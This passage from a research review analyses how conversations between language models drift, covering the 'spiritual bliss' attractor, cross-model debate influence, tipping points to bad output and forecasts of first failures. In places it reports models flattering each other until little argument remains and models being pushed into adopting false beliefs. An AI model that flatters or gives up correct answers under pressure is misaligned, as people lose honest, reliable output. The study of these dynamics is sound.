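One candidate is the amount left to say. Suppose warmth closes 10% of the gap to its maximum each turn, the amount left to say falls by 5% each turn, and visible excitement is the product of the two. Excitement peaks at 0.39 at turn 11, drops to 0.21 by turn 30 and then fades toward zero, even though warmth never decreases.

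This shows little more than that feedback and silence are compatible, because two freely chosen rates can produce a curve that rises and then falls. To turn it into an explanation, researchers would have to measure warmth and new content separately, fit the two rates to the first ten turns, and show that the fitted rates predict when the excitement peaks.

### An undefined character

The writer nostalgebraist offers a different account in the online essay "The Void", which the interviewers summarise. Like the persona selection model, the essay treats the assistant as a character that a language model plays, but it adds that nobody properly defined that character. The model has to fill the gap with patterns from human writing, its later training and guesses about what such a character would be like. In self-play, the character has no user to help, so it would make sense for the copies to start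 asking each other what they are, and human writing on that question contains plenty of mysticism.

This account fits the opening topics better than the endings. An undefined character could be filled in many ways, so one might expect the endings to vary a lot from run to run, but for Opus 4 they varied little. The account needs an extra assumption to explain why the model nearly always fills in the character the same way.

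The account also fits later models poorly. Bowman thinks that what models have read about language models increasingly shapes how they behave. The bliss ending received a lot of publicity in 2025, so a model that relies on clues about how Claude acts should have become more likely to reproduce it. Instead, the ending disappeared. But Bowman also says that developers have a lot of control over what their models read and when, and Anthropic may have trained later models to have a more definite character. The disappearance is therefore only weak evidence against the account.

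### Running out of disagreement

*'Spiritual bliss' attractor state*, an online post, compares three explanations and favors the one based on the conversation itself. In this account, each speaker has a hidden position that changes in response to the other's last message. Every turn raises some property of the conversation, which ends up where that property is highest. The post proposes four candidates for the property: simplicity, confidence, how much the conversation refers to itself, and how hard its claims are to contradict.

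On the last of these explanations, two agreeable speakers each drop whatever the other might dispute. A claim about flatworms is easier to dispute than "everything is one". Spiritual language would then come to dominate the conversation even if Claude had no special liking for it.

Later models help narrow the list. Mythos Preview spends half its conversations on uncertainty, so rising confidence can't be the general rule. GPT-5.2's protocols and decision procedures contain many details that a second engineer could dispute, which is a problem for the version about contradiction. Mythos Preview's circular goodbyes refer to themselves a great deal, and Opus 4.6's single emoji are about as simple as a message can be. But with four properties, one will fit almost any ending, so the idea is testable only if someone picks the property before running the conversations.

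The same post considers whether the models simply prefer bliss. When Anthropic showed Claude the transcripts, it described them as joyous and concluded that such conversations ought to continue, which supports this explanation. But when the copies could leave, they typically did so before reaching the blissful part. The post also questions whether Claude's choices between tasks reveal any strong preference for such states, noting that one of its highest-rated tasks was writing a guide to building a low-cost water filter.

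A third possibility in the post is that bliss is a breakdown, for example because identical copies lose track of which one is which. If so, bliss should be less common when the two speakers are different models.

### Falling entropy

The remaining explanation begins with the silence and works backwards. *Entropy* measures how uncertain the next token is. If p is the probability of each possible token, the entropy in bits is

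H = −Σ p log₂ p.

As a conversation grows more uniform, each message makes the next one easier to predict, so entropy falls. A choice among eight equally likely tokens has an entropy of 3 bits, while a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 95% and 5% has 0.29 bits. The conversation ends in repetition or empty messages. On this view, spiritual language is only one way to reach that end, and any topic could lead there.

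This explains something that Alexander's account leaves out, and it applies to GPT-5.2's loops and Olmo's repeated paragraphs as well as Claude's blank messages. But the usual justification for it is weak. Training teaches a model to predict text accurately, which is different from teaching it to write predictable text. When many words could plausibly come next, an accurate model should spread its probability across them.

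Falling entropy is also weak evidence because it is so common. In any source whose statistics stay the same over time, the average uncertainty about the next symbol cannot rise as more of the past becomes available. This applies to a long novel as well as to two chatbots talking, but the novel's uncertainty levels off well above zero because the plot keeps moving. The distinctive prediction is that entropy in self-play falls nearly to zero.

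The "hi" conversations are some evidence against any claim that the text's unpredictability falls steadily from the start, because Mythos Preview's stories grew more elaborate for 50 turns or more before they collapsed. But elaborate stories can still be predictable word by word, so only a direct measurement would settle the question.

### Telling the explanations apart

The gain is the easiest quantity to measure, using paired conversations like those suggested earlier for testing reminders. At turn 10, researchers could replace the last message in one conversation of each pair with a more spiritual one that raises the score by 0.2. Five turns later, the average gap between the paired scores should have shrunk to 0.15 if the gain is 0.95, or grown to 0.32 if it is 1.1.

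Researchers could test whether an undefined character causes the drift by writing a long, specific description of a person who is as warm and curious as Claude and has a job, opinions and a past. Two copies of the model would then play this person. If Alexander's explanation is right, they will still drift toward bliss, because the person has all the traits that cause the bias. If the cause is a gap in the character, the added detail should largely prevent the drift.

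Telling one copy to question every claim would test the account based on disagreement. If that account is right, vague spiritual statements should lose their advantage, and the conversation should end somewhere else. Under Alexander's account, the questioning copy would slow the drift by removing some of the warmth, but the remaining warmth should still push the conversation in the same direction.

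Measuring entropy requires the model's probabilities, which open models provide. If falling entropy drives a conversation into repetition, entropy should drop before the wording starts to repeat, and the size of the drop should predict how many turns later the loop begins. If entropy drops only once the loop is under way, the drop is just another measure of the loop.

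## When two different models talk

If the bliss ending came from identical copies losing track of which one is which, it should be rarer between two different models. But in one conversation from *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, the informal survey from the previous section, two different models reached a somewhat similar ending. Grok and Claude Sonnet invented a colour called "synchroil", wrote a covenant to honour it and performed a rite. Sonnet then warned that they were repeating themselves. Grok agreed, and they ended by sending each other the same wave emoji between black squares.

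Ko and Geiping tested mixed play on a much larger scale to find out whether each model has its own attractor and, if so, where a conversation ends up when the two speakers' attractors differ.

### The debates

The debates used seven models: Claude Haiku, Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano, Grok 4.1, Nvidia's Nemotron and Qwen 3.5. Each debate covered one of 20 topics, such as zoos, school uniforms or tuition-free college. The system prompt described an online forum and gave one speaker a case in favour and the other a case against, each presented as a view the speaker "intrinsically" held. Each debate opened with a neutral question and ran for 20 turns.

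Self-play debates serve as the reference. A model's self-play endpoint on a topic is the embedding of its reply at the final turn, averaged over the two roles. Ko and Geiping centred the embeddings by topic to remove what all debates on the same topic, such as zoos, have in common. A mixed-play endpoint is the same measurement when a model debates a different one.

The mixed-play results list 17 pairings. Qwen and Grok appear twice, in opposite orders, and GPT-4.1 nano debated only GPT-4o mini.

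Ko and Geiping also ran self-play debates in which neither speaker had a side to defend. The models' opinions still settled at different levels, with Grok more supportive of the proposals and Claude Haiku slightly opposed, so the assigned roles can't be the only source of the differences between models.

### Does each model have its own region?

Ko and Geiping's main separation score can't fall below one, so it is no evidence of separate regions that every model scores above one. Their appendix contains more useful figures. One is a centroid score, which works out as

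(rival's spread + squared gap between the two centres) / own spread,

where a model's spread is the average squared distance of its endpoints from their centre. The main score is exactly one more than this for every model in the table, as the algebra requires.

The table also lists the spreads, so we can calculate the gap. Grok's spread is 0.312, Gemini's is 0.072 and Grok's centroid score against Gemini is 0.55, so the squared gap is 0.55 × 0.312 − 0.072 = 0.100. If both models' endpoints came from a single distribution, samples of 20 topics would still leave a squared gap of about (0.312 + 0.072)/20 = 0.019. The actual squared gap is about five times that. For the other models and their nearest rivals, it is between 5 and 17 times the chance value, so the models' average endpoints really do differ.

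However, the regions are often broad. The appendix reports an F-ratio, which divides the variance among the models' centres by one model's own spread. It ranges from 0.51 for Claude Opus to 4.10 for Gemini, and is below one for five of the eight models. Claude Opus is the eighth model and appears only in self-play. Even these ratios look too high, because the published variance among the centres is 0.29, while the centroid scores are compatible with at most 0.17.

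If a model has a single attractor, its debates on different topics should also become more alike. Between the first turn and the last, the spread across topics fell by 40% for Gemini, 37% for GPT-4o mini and 13% for Qwen. It rose for the other five models, more than doubling for Claude Opus. Six of the models have exactly the same spread at turn 1, presumably because that turn is the fixed opening question. Some of the change may therefore have happened in one step, when the models began writing.

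Ko and Geiping also checked whether endpoints cluster by model or by topic. On a scale from −1 to 1, the clustering score for models was 0.07, which is weak support for separate regions. The score for topics was −0.03, but a low score was almost guaranteed because centring had already removed the average differences between topics.

### Four ways to measure influence

For one topic, let s_A and s_B be the self-play endpoints of models A and B, and let m_A and m_B be their endpoints when they debate each other. *Pair contraction* is the fraction by which the gap between the models shrinks:

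C = 1 − ‖m_A − m_B‖ / ‖s_A − s_B‖.

Ko and Geiping then draw a line from s_A to s_B and split A's movement into two parts. *Partnerward pull* is how far A has moved along the line, as a fraction of its length:

α_A = (m_A − s_A)·(s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖².

*Off-axis drift*, δ, is how far A has moved sideways, also as a fraction of the line's length:

δ_A = ‖(m_A − s_A) − α_A(s_B − s_A)‖ / ‖s_B − s_A‖.

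Finally, the *dominance* of A over B is the pull on B minus the pull on A.

Suppose s_A is at (0, 0) and s_B is at (10, 0). In mixed play, A ends at (2, 3) and B at (5, −1). The gap has shrunk from 10 to 5, so contraction is 50%. A has moved 2 units toward B and 3 units sideways, which gives a pull of 0.2 and a drift of 0.3. B has a pull of 0.5 and a drift of 0.1. A's dominance over B is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

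Mean contraction across the 17 pairings was 23.6%. It ranged from −1.3% for the Grok and Gemini pair, which ended slightly further apart than in self-play, to 68.0% for the GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano pair. Average pull ranged from 0.266 for Claude Haiku to 0.665 for GPT-4.1 nano, and every model's average drift was between 0.73 and 0.89. Ko and Geiping conclude that Claude Haiku resists influence and attracts its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano is easily moved.

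### Pull without influence

A positive pull doesn't show that one model has influenced another. Suppose A usually ends at (0, 0) and B at (4, 0), but A's self-play run happens to end at (0, 3). A then debates B, isn't influenced, and ends at its usual (0, 0). From A's self-play endpoint, the vector to B's endpoint is (4, −3) and the vector to A's debate endpoint is (0, −3), so the pull is 9/25 = 0.36. If the self-play run had ended at (0, −3), the pull would also be 0.36.

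The accident in the self-play endpoint enters the formula twice, once in A's movement and once in the line to B, and the two don't cancel. In a space with many dimensions, where most accidents are sideways, a model without any influence from its partner has an expected pull of about

α_A = σ_A² / (squared gap between centres + σ_A² + σ_B²),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the run-to-run variances of the two models' endpoints. This is always positive. It is also larger for models whose endpoints vary more, so a merely erratic model looks malleable.

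The same noise produces off-axis drift. If self-play and mixed-play endpoints are equally noisy, then two runs of A differ by 2σ_A² on average, which makes

δ² = 2α − α².

A drift of 0.8 would then come with a pull of 0.4, since 0.64 = 0.8 − 0.16. Across all pairings, drift averaged 0.82 and pull about 0.46. If the drift were entirely noise, it would produce a pull of 0.42.

Ko and Geiping's appendix includes a control that helps show how much of the drift is noise. They replaced each mixed-play endpoint with the same model's self-play endpoint on another topic, where the partner can't have had any effect. Average drift was 0.75 in the control and 0.82 in the real debates. They report no such control for pull, but the formula above gives a rough value.

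| Model | Pairings | Pull | Drift | Drift in control | Pull implied by control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 5 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| Grok 4.1 | 6 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 5 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Nemotron | 5 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.69 |

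Pull clearly exceeds the control for Gemini and GPT-4o mini, and by a smaller margin for Qwen and Nemotron. It doesn't exceed the control for Grok, Claude Haiku or GPT-4.1 nano. The control probably overstates the noise, because endpoints on different topics differ partly because of the topics themselves, as well as by chance. But the ranking of models by malleability is still unreliable, especially at the top, where GPT-4.1 nano's figure comes from a single partner.

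### Which dominance scores survive

Dominance has the same problem, because noise makes the more variable model look dominated. Qwen dominated Grok by 0.23 in one order and by 0.26 in the other. This agreement is weak evidence of real influence, because both figures use the same self-play endpoints, and Grok's are more than twice as spread out as Qwen's. If all of that spread were noise, it would produce a dominance of 0.20 to 0.36, depending on how far apart the models' centres are, so Qwen may have had no special influence on Grok.

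Claude Haiku's dominance over Gemini is much harder to attribute to noise. Gemini's endpoints vary less than any other model's, so noise could produce a pull on it of only about 0.10 in this pairing. The measured dominance is 0.48 (95% interval 0.37 to 0.60). Claude Haiku also leads GPT-4o mini by 0.51, again more than noise could produce. Ko and Geiping say that Claude Haiku dominates all its partners, but its lead over Qwen is 0.04, with an interval that includes zero.

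The result also depends on the averaging method. Ko and Geiping's main figures compare endpoints topic by topic. When they instead averaged each model's endpoints over all topics before comparing them, the sign of dominance changed in 7 of the 17 pairings.

### Why contraction is better evidence

Contraction doesn't have this bias. If neither model influences the other, their mixed-play endpoints are on average as far apart as their self-play endpoints, so contraction is close to zero. The 95% intervals exclude zero for 13 of the 17 pairings. With a different embedding model, mean contraction was 26.5% instead of 23.6%, and the same pairings had the highest and lowest contraction.

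Another possible explanation is that two speakers in one debate usually end up discussing the same thing. If a debate about zoos turns to breeding programmes, both final replies will mention them even if neither model has changed its style. The self-play endpoints come from separate debates, so they lack this source of similarity. Centring by topic removes what all zoo debates have in common, but not the subjects that one debate turned to.

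The averaged comparison largely resolves this objection. A shared thread makes the two speakers' replies on that topic more alike, but it doesn't bring their average styles over 20 topics closer. If shared threads explained the contraction, averaging over topics first would remove most of it. Instead, mean contraction rose to 44.0%. This figure is the better measure of whether the models' general styles became more alike, and it suggests that they did, although it ignores topic-specific differences and Ko and Geiping regard it as an overstatement.

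*Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026) reports a similar mix of convergence and difference in larger groups. The behaviour profiles of agents in groups of different models had a cosine similarity of 0.56, compared with 0.85 in groups of copies of one model. Copies would resemble each other anyway, so this comparison alone doesn't show how much the models influenced one another. But similarity in the mixed groups rose to 0.77 when the agents could see one another's real model names, which shows that the models adjust to more than the style of the messages they receive.

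### Which habits pass between models

Embeddings show that a model has moved but not how its writing has changed. Ko and Geiping therefore had a language model score each turn for traits such as agreement, flattery and meta-commentary (remarks about the conversation itself). They measure transfer as a model's average score with a given partner minus its average in self-play. This measure is sounder than pull because noise doesn't bias a difference between two averages.

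Claude Haiku had the highest meta-commentary score in self-play, at 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, followed by Qwen at 0.12. Models that debated Claude Haiku scored 0.15 higher on average than they did in self-play. No other partner raised the score by more than 0.04. Claude Haiku's partners also used more boldface and mentioned being an AI more often. Flattery rose most with Gemini (by 0.12), Qwen (0.10) and GPT-4o mini (0.08) as partners.

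In a debate between Claude Haiku and Gemini about banning phones in schools, Haiku kept asking whether they had tested their consensus or only reinforced it. Gemini called this a "critical metacognitive insight" and later wrote about how abstract the discussion had become. In a debate about school uniforms, Gemini and GPT-4o mini praised each other until hardly any argument was left.

In these transcripts, Gemini may have picked up a habit from Claude Haiku, or it may only have answered the question. If one speaker asks whether a debate is going in circles, any relevant reply will be about the debate. Grok agrees with its partners less than any other model does, and their agreement scores were 0.28 below their self-play averages. Similarly, they may have become more argumentative, or Grok may have said more things they would disagree with anyway.

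Models adapt to the text in front of them. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) found that models' replies almost always matched the style of their context significantly better than they matched a random control, which is the kind of baseline that pull lacks. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) found that ChatGPT shifts toward its users' style much more than people shift toward each other's, while users adapt to ChatGPT about as much as they would to another person. If two models both adapt this readily, the one that adapts less will appear to dominate.

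Judgements may spread in the same lopsided way. In *Contagion Networks* (2026), three agents from the same model family had different preferences as evaluators, and each agent's preferences influenced the others. The most influential agent had an average effect of 0.24 and the least influential 0.15, but with only two seeds, that difference could easily be chance.

### Similar style, different opinions

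Two models' replies can become more similar without the models agreeing on the topic. After every turn, Ko and Geiping asked each model to rate six statements about the topic from 1 to 5. When paired with a different model, Gemini, Qwen and the GPT models generally moved toward neutral, whichever side they had been assigned. In some debates, a GPT model assigned to oppose the proposal became more supportive of it. Grok stayed strongly supportive, even where its replies grew similar to its partner's in the embedding space.

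These results show that debates do not consistently end in either compromise or extremes. They also limit what we can infer about persuasion from the embeddings, because a shared writing style accounts for much of the distance between endpoints.

Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, measured agreement directly, though in pairs of the same model. Two copies received opposite personas and discussed a choice between two options for ten rounds. Each round was either agreement or disagreement, so the conversation became a two-state chain like the one for refusals. If b is the chance of moving from disagreement to agreement, and a is the chance of moving back, then the predicted share of pairs in agreement after t rounds is

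p(t) = [b/(a + b)] × (1 − (1 − a − b)^t).

For example, with b = 0.2 and a = 0.05, agreement levels off at 80%, and the remaining gap to that level shrinks by a quarter each round.

This formula predicts both a level and a speed, which Ko and Geiping's measures don't. Its average error was 7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a model that predicts the same share at every round. That baseline is easy to beat because Simhi and colleagues kept only conversations that began in disagreement. The true curve therefore starts at zero, and almost any curve that rises and levels off would fit it better than a constant. The formula also describes the pooled share, so a good fit doesn't show that each pair behaves like the chain. Some pairs may agree quickly while others never agree.

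### How strong is a partner's influence per turn?

Ko and Geiping compare where debates end, but the size of the contraction also carries information about speed. The formula for alternating models in the section on rewriting gives the level at which each of two models settles if every reply depends only on the message before it. If both have the same retention factor φ, the gap that remains between them is

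(1 − φ)/(1 + φ)

of the gap between their self-play levels. With φ = 0.8, only 11% of the gap would remain, which is a contraction of 89%. The 44% that Ko and Geiping found after averaging over topics would require φ = 0.28. But then self-play debates would complete 92% of their movement within two turns, and the plotted trajectories separate gradually.

So the simplest model fails. The likely reason is that a model's own earlier replies count for more than its partner's. Suppose a reply keeps a fraction u of the model's own last deviation and picks up a fraction w of its partner's:

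x_A(t+1) = (1 − u − w)μ_A + u·x_A(t) + w·x_B(t) + noise,

where μ_A is A's self-play level. In self-play the two speakers share a level, and the retention factor is u + w. In mixed play, the fraction of the gap that remains is

(1 − u − w)/(1 − u + w).

If u + w is 0.8 and contraction is 44%, then u is 0.72 and w is 0.08. A partner's influence of 8% per turn would be hard to notice in any single reply, yet it closes almost half the gap in the long run. The value of 0.8 is only an illustration, because Ko and Geiping didn't estimate a rate, though one could be estimated from their self-play debates. Researchers could then estimate w from the first ten turns of a mixed debate and predict the contraction at turn 20.

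This resembles older models of how people's opinions change. In the DeGroot model, everyone repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the group's opinions. With ordinary weights, the group always reaches a consensus. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, people also stay partly attached to their initial opinions, so differences can last. The partial contraction in Ko and Geiping's debates fits this kind of model better, although each language model seems to stay attached to its usual style rather than its first message.

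He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, fitted both opinion models to groups of five copies of a language model. The copies started with different attitudes to a fictional person called Noah and discussed him for 20 rounds. Their fitted susceptibility to others ranged from 0.82 to 0.98 out of 1. DeepSeek V3 followed the DeGroot model almost perfectly, with a total error of 0.009, compared with 1.10 for Mistral Large.

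However, the experimenters prompted the agents to combine others' messages with their own previous opinions, so they had partly built the averaging in. A small error can also be uninformative, because once all five agents hold the same opinion, any set of weights that adds up to 1 predicts that they will keep it. The fit for the DeepSeek agents may be so good because they agreed early, in which case the later rounds provide no evidence of who influenced whom.

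### Attraction or just style

A model can have a recognisable endpoint without an attractor. Claude Haiku's final replies would form a cluster even if all its replies were equally reflective, whatever came before them. But its meta-commentary score rose from 0.07 in the first three turns to 0.48 in the last three, so the habit develops during the debate, and a constant style doesn't fully explain the cluster.

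But a trait that develops hasn't necessarily settled. Across all the debates, agreement rose from 0.28 in the earliest turns to 0.69 in the latest, and the text was still moving away from its original topic when the debates stopped. The endpoints only show where the debates were at turn 20, and longer debates might have drifted further.

Swapping partners mid-debate would be a better test. Gemini could debate Claude Haiku for ten turns, then a second copy of Gemini could take over Claude Haiku's side and continue from the same transcript. If Gemini's meta-commentary disappears at once, Gemini was only responding to the latest message. If it stays high, the transcript is keeping the conversation in a new pattern. If it fades over several turns to the level of ordinary Gemini self-play, that level behaves like an attractor. The speed of the return would also test the model above, because it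 should match the retention factor from self-play.

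## Forecasting when and where a conversation will change

Researchers fitted most of the models described so far to conversations that had already ended. Forecasting is a harder test, because the researcher has to fix the prediction before seeing the outcome, and the prediction has to beat a simple guess. Perez and colleagues took a step in this direction when they used ten generations of rewriting to estimate where the text would be at the fiftieth. Other researchers have built models to predict when output will turn bad, when a language model will give its first wrong answer, or which state it will move to next.

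### When good output turns bad

Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, derived a formula for how many good words a model writes before it switches to bad ones. They start with a single attention head. Each word is a vector, and the dot product of two vectors is larger when they are longer or point in more similar directions. At each step, the head averages the vectors of all the words so far, giving more weight to those whose dot product with the latest word's vector is larger. The next word is the one whose vector has the largest dot product with that average.

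Let G be the vector for good words, B for bad words and P for the prompt. After n good words, the average is proportional to

e^(P·G) P + n e^(G·G) G.

Good and bad words tie when this average has the same dot product with G as with B. Solving for n gives the tipping point

n* = e^(P·G − G·G) × (P·G − P·B) / (G·B − G·G).

Each good word in the prompt reduces n* by one. The numerator contains the prompt's bias toward good words, and the denominator measures how much each good word written shifts the average toward bad ones.

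If P·G = 1, P·B = 0.5, G·G = 1 and G·B = 1.1, then n* = 0.5/0.1 = 5 words. Raising P·G to 2 delays the switch to about 41 words, while lowering G·B to 1.05 instead doubles n* from 5 to 10. The forecast is therefore very sensitive to small errors in the vectors when G·B and G·G are close. If G·B is below G·G, a head that starts with good words never switches.

Johnson and Huo checked one case, in which the formula and a simulation of the same head both gave a tipping point of ten words. The formula is exact for that head, so the match confirms the algebra but doesn't test a language model. They also conclude that being polite to a chatbot has a negligible effect on the tipping point. This follows from their assumption that words like "please" have a dot product of about zero with both G and B.

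*Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) describes the first test on real models. Johnson and Huo applied a revised formula to six small models with 124 to 410 million parameters, using activations near the last layer for the prompt, six good phrases and six bad ones. They report that the formula was right in 16 of 18 cases, compared with 13 for a baseline that always predicts an immediate switch.

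The 16 and 13 in that comparison may measure different things. Elsewhere in the paper, 16 is the number of cases in which two methods of detecting bad content agreed, while 13 is a number of correct timings. On timing alone, the formula correctly predicted whether the switch would be immediate or delayed in 15 of 16 cases, excluding two close calls. Even if the comparison is valid, a method that is right 72% of the time would get at least 16 of 18 cases right about 9% of the time. The 18 cases also come from only three prompts.

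The forecast also overlaps with the outcome it is meant to predict. The method generates one token and predicts an immediate switch if the result is closer to the bad phrases. The observed switch is the first token at which the same comparison favours the bad phrases, so an immediate switch seems to have already happened when the method predicts it. Separate readings of whole sentences are a more independent check, and they disagreed with the token measure in two cases, both involving negation. "The Earth is not flat" has a vector close to that of "flat" but the opposite meaning.

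Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, extended the theory to many layers and to a model with 12 billion parameters. Without fitting any parameters, they correctly sorted 19 of 21 cases into immediate and delayed switches. Always predicting an immediate switch would get about 15 right if immediate switches were as common as in the earlier test. These scores are weak evidence of how well the formula predicts the length of a delay, which someone watching a long conversation would want to know. Applying the formula also requires access to a model's activations, which outsiders don't have for most commercial chatbots.

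### The turn of the first failure

Medical researchers use survival analysis to study how long patients live after a diagnosis. The same method can estimate how long a chatbot lasts before its first mistake. The *hazard* h(t) is the probability of a first failure at turn t, given that none has happened yet. The probability of getting through t turns without failing is

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

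With a constant hazard of 10%, 43% of conversations get through eight turns.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, applied this to nine models that had answered a question correctly and then faced up to eight follow-ups designed to change their minds. Some follow-ups appealed to experts, for example, and others were rude. The inputs were the model's identity, the subject, the difficulty, the length of the prompts and several measures of semantic drift, including the distance between the embeddings of successive prompts. Their best models predict the time of failure T from

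ln T = μ + σε,

where μ is a weighted sum of the inputs, ε is random and σ sets the spread.

The models were fitted to 80% of the conversations and tested on the rest. The best ones put 87% of comparable pairs in the right order of failure, compared with 86% for the Cox model, a standard alternative, and 50% for guessing.

The predicted probabilities are less impressive. Li and colleagues measure their accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, where lower is better. The Cox model averaged 0.34, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always predicting 50%. One of the best models at predicting the order of failures averaged 0.18, but scored 0.26 and 0.27 in rounds 3 and 4. Most of its advantage comes from the first and last rounds. Another version had a nearly perfect score of 0.000 in round 8. The scoring may have left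 out conversations that never failed, which would make the last rounds much easier to predict.

The time model's inputs may also reveal when a conversation failed. They summarize drift over the whole conversation and include cumulative drift, the sum of the distances between successive prompts. Suppose each distance is 0.3 and the record stops at the first failure. The total is 0.3 for a conversation that fails at turn 2 and 2.1 for one that reaches turn 8, so a model could infer the time of failure from the total. This might explain why Li and colleagues found, to their surprise, that cumulative drift was protective. They also report that conversations in the top quarter for cumulative drift typically failed after about four rounds, which seems to contradict that finding.

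They then built a warning system that estimates the probability of failure in the next two turns, 1 − S(t + 2)/S(t), and raises an alert when that probability is high. They compared the system with a simple threshold on drift.

| | Survival model | Drift threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alert before failure (88 failing conversations) | 76% | 62% |
| False alert (52 conversations that never failed) | 19% | 32% |

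About 87% of the conversations with an alert went on to fail, compared with 63% of all conversations. The median warning came two turns before the failure. This would be a useful forecast if it used only information available at the time, but it uses totals for the whole conversation, which a live system wouldn't have. Each model's own failure rate at each turn would be a better baseline than the overall 63%, because some models may fail sooner than others whatever the prompts.

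Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, show why such a baseline needs a separate rate for each turn. They ran 84,540 trials of a version of the marshmallow test, in which an agent can take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. About 6% took the small reward at the start. If the same share of the remaining agents had taken it at each later step, 72% would have taken it by the end, but only about 18% did. The rate can fall even if no agent becomes more patient, because the least patient agents drop out first. Someone who fitted a curve to the first few steps could easily mistake this fall for adaptation.

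### Rules that switch

A single linear rule has one resting point, so it can't describe a model that stays factual for a while and then adopts a false belief. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, use several linear rules and let a Markov chain choose which one applies. Their inputs are a model's activations at the end of each sentence as it reasons step by step, which they compress to a list of 40 numbers, x. The next state is

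x(t+1) = x(t) + M_z x(t) + b_z + noise,

where z is the current *regime*, and each regime has its own matrix M, constant b and amount of noise. With one number instead of 40, 1 + M would be the retention factor.

One study fitted a switching model with four regimes to about 40,000 transitions from eight open language models. On held-out reasoning, the switching model explained 68% of the variance in the next state, compared with 51% for a single linear rule. A rule fitted to Llama-2-70B on mathematics problems explained 73% on similar problems and 65% on a different task, but only 37% to 48% on Mistral-7B. The regimes therefore seem to be partly specific to each language model.

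Predicting no change might have done nearly as well as the single linear rule. For a single score with a stable spread, if a linear rule explains 51% of the variance, successive states have a correlation of 0.71, and predicting no change would explain 43%. Carson and Reisizadeh removed transitions in which the activations barely moved, which a no-change forecast would have predicted well.

There may be a data leak here too. The prediction uses the probability of each regime, which the paper defines from the states so far, but it also says these probabilities come from forward–backward inference, which normally uses later states as well. If it did so here, the prediction partly relied on information from the state being predicted.

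The most relevant experiment for persona drift followed Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B through about 50 sentences of reasoning while prompts introduced misinformation. Their belief in the false claim usually stayed near 0 or jumped to near 1. A three-regime dynamical model predicted which side of 0.5 the belief would end on with 88% accuracy for Llama and 85% for Gemma. The baselines reached 62% to 78% according to the paper's text, but 52% to 68% according to its table. The difficulty of the forecast depends on when it is made, because it is easy to predict that belief will stay close to 1 once it is there.

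Forecasts for systems like this should give the probability of each outcome instead of one expected score. Suppose belief is 0.1 in the factual regime and 0.9 in the other, and each sentence has a 2% chance of causing a permanent switch from the factual regime to the other. The average forecast 30 sentences ahead is 0.46, but no run will be near that value. It is much more informative to forecast a 55% chance of 0.1 and a 45% chance of 0.9.

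### Detailed balance and potentials

Some Markov chains have a property that makes their long-run behaviour easy to calculate. Imagine 1,000 long conversations in which each reply is warm, neutral or curt. At any time, 500 are warm, 300 are neutral and 200 are curt. Each turn, 60 conversations go from warm to neutral and 60 go back. Another 50 go each way between warm and curt, and 30 go each way between neutral and curt. This is *detailed balance*, in which the traffic between every pair of states is equal in both directions. In symbols, for any states f and g,

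π(f)P(f→g) = π(g)P(g→f),

where π is the long-run share of time in a state and P is the probability of a transition.

A chain with detailed balance has a *potential* V, a height for each state such that

V(f) − V(g) = ln[P(f→g)/P(g→f)].

Here a warm conversation turns neutral with probability 60/500 = 0.12, and a neutral one turns warm with probability 60/300 = 0.2. If we set V to 0 for warm, V is ln(0.2/0.12) = 0.51 for neutral and, by the same method, 0.92 for curt. A state's long-run share is proportional to e^(−V), so the state with the lowest V, warm, is the most common.

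Now suppose that at each turn a conversation moves from warm to neutral, neutral to curt, or curt to warm with probability 0.3, and makes the reverse move with probability 0.1. Each state still has a stable share of one third, but conversations tend to circulate in one direction. No potential can describe this, because every step in that direction would have to go downhill, yet three steps would return the conversation to its starting height.

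Detailed balance therefore rules out a three-step cycle that runs mostly in one direction. It allows two-step cycles, and every stable two-state chain satisfies it automatically, including the refusal chain described earlier, so testing for it requires at least three states.

Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, tested for detailed balance in agents that turn one state into another. In one task, a model received a word whose letters add up to 100 (A = 1, Z = 26) and had to produce another such word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually went to "ATTITUDE", after which 98% of its attempts were invalid or repeated the word. GPT-5 Nano produced 645 different words. Multiplying its transition probabilities around loops of three words gave roughly the same result in both directions, as detailed balance requires.

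They also estimated a potential for each state and compared the differences in potential with the measured log ratios. The table gives the correlation, along with the correlations from the same procedure on shuffled transitions and on transitions simulated to have detailed balance.

| Task | Correlation | Shuffled | Balanced by design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing formulas to fit data | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
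| Words that add up to 100 (GPT-5 Nano) | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Five-letter words beginning with S | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Random strings (GPT-5 Nano) | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.86 |

These controls show that fitting alone doesn't produce the high correlations. But Song and colleagues fitted the potentials to the same transitions they used for the test, so the 0.92 isn't a forecast. They could test prediction by estimating the potentials from half the transitions and predicting the ratios in the other half. The main comparison also leaves out every pair of states seen in only one direction, which is about 93% of the connected pairs in the formula task. Song and colleagues found that most of these pairs were consistent with the potentials, but many had appeared only once and so provide little evidence either way.

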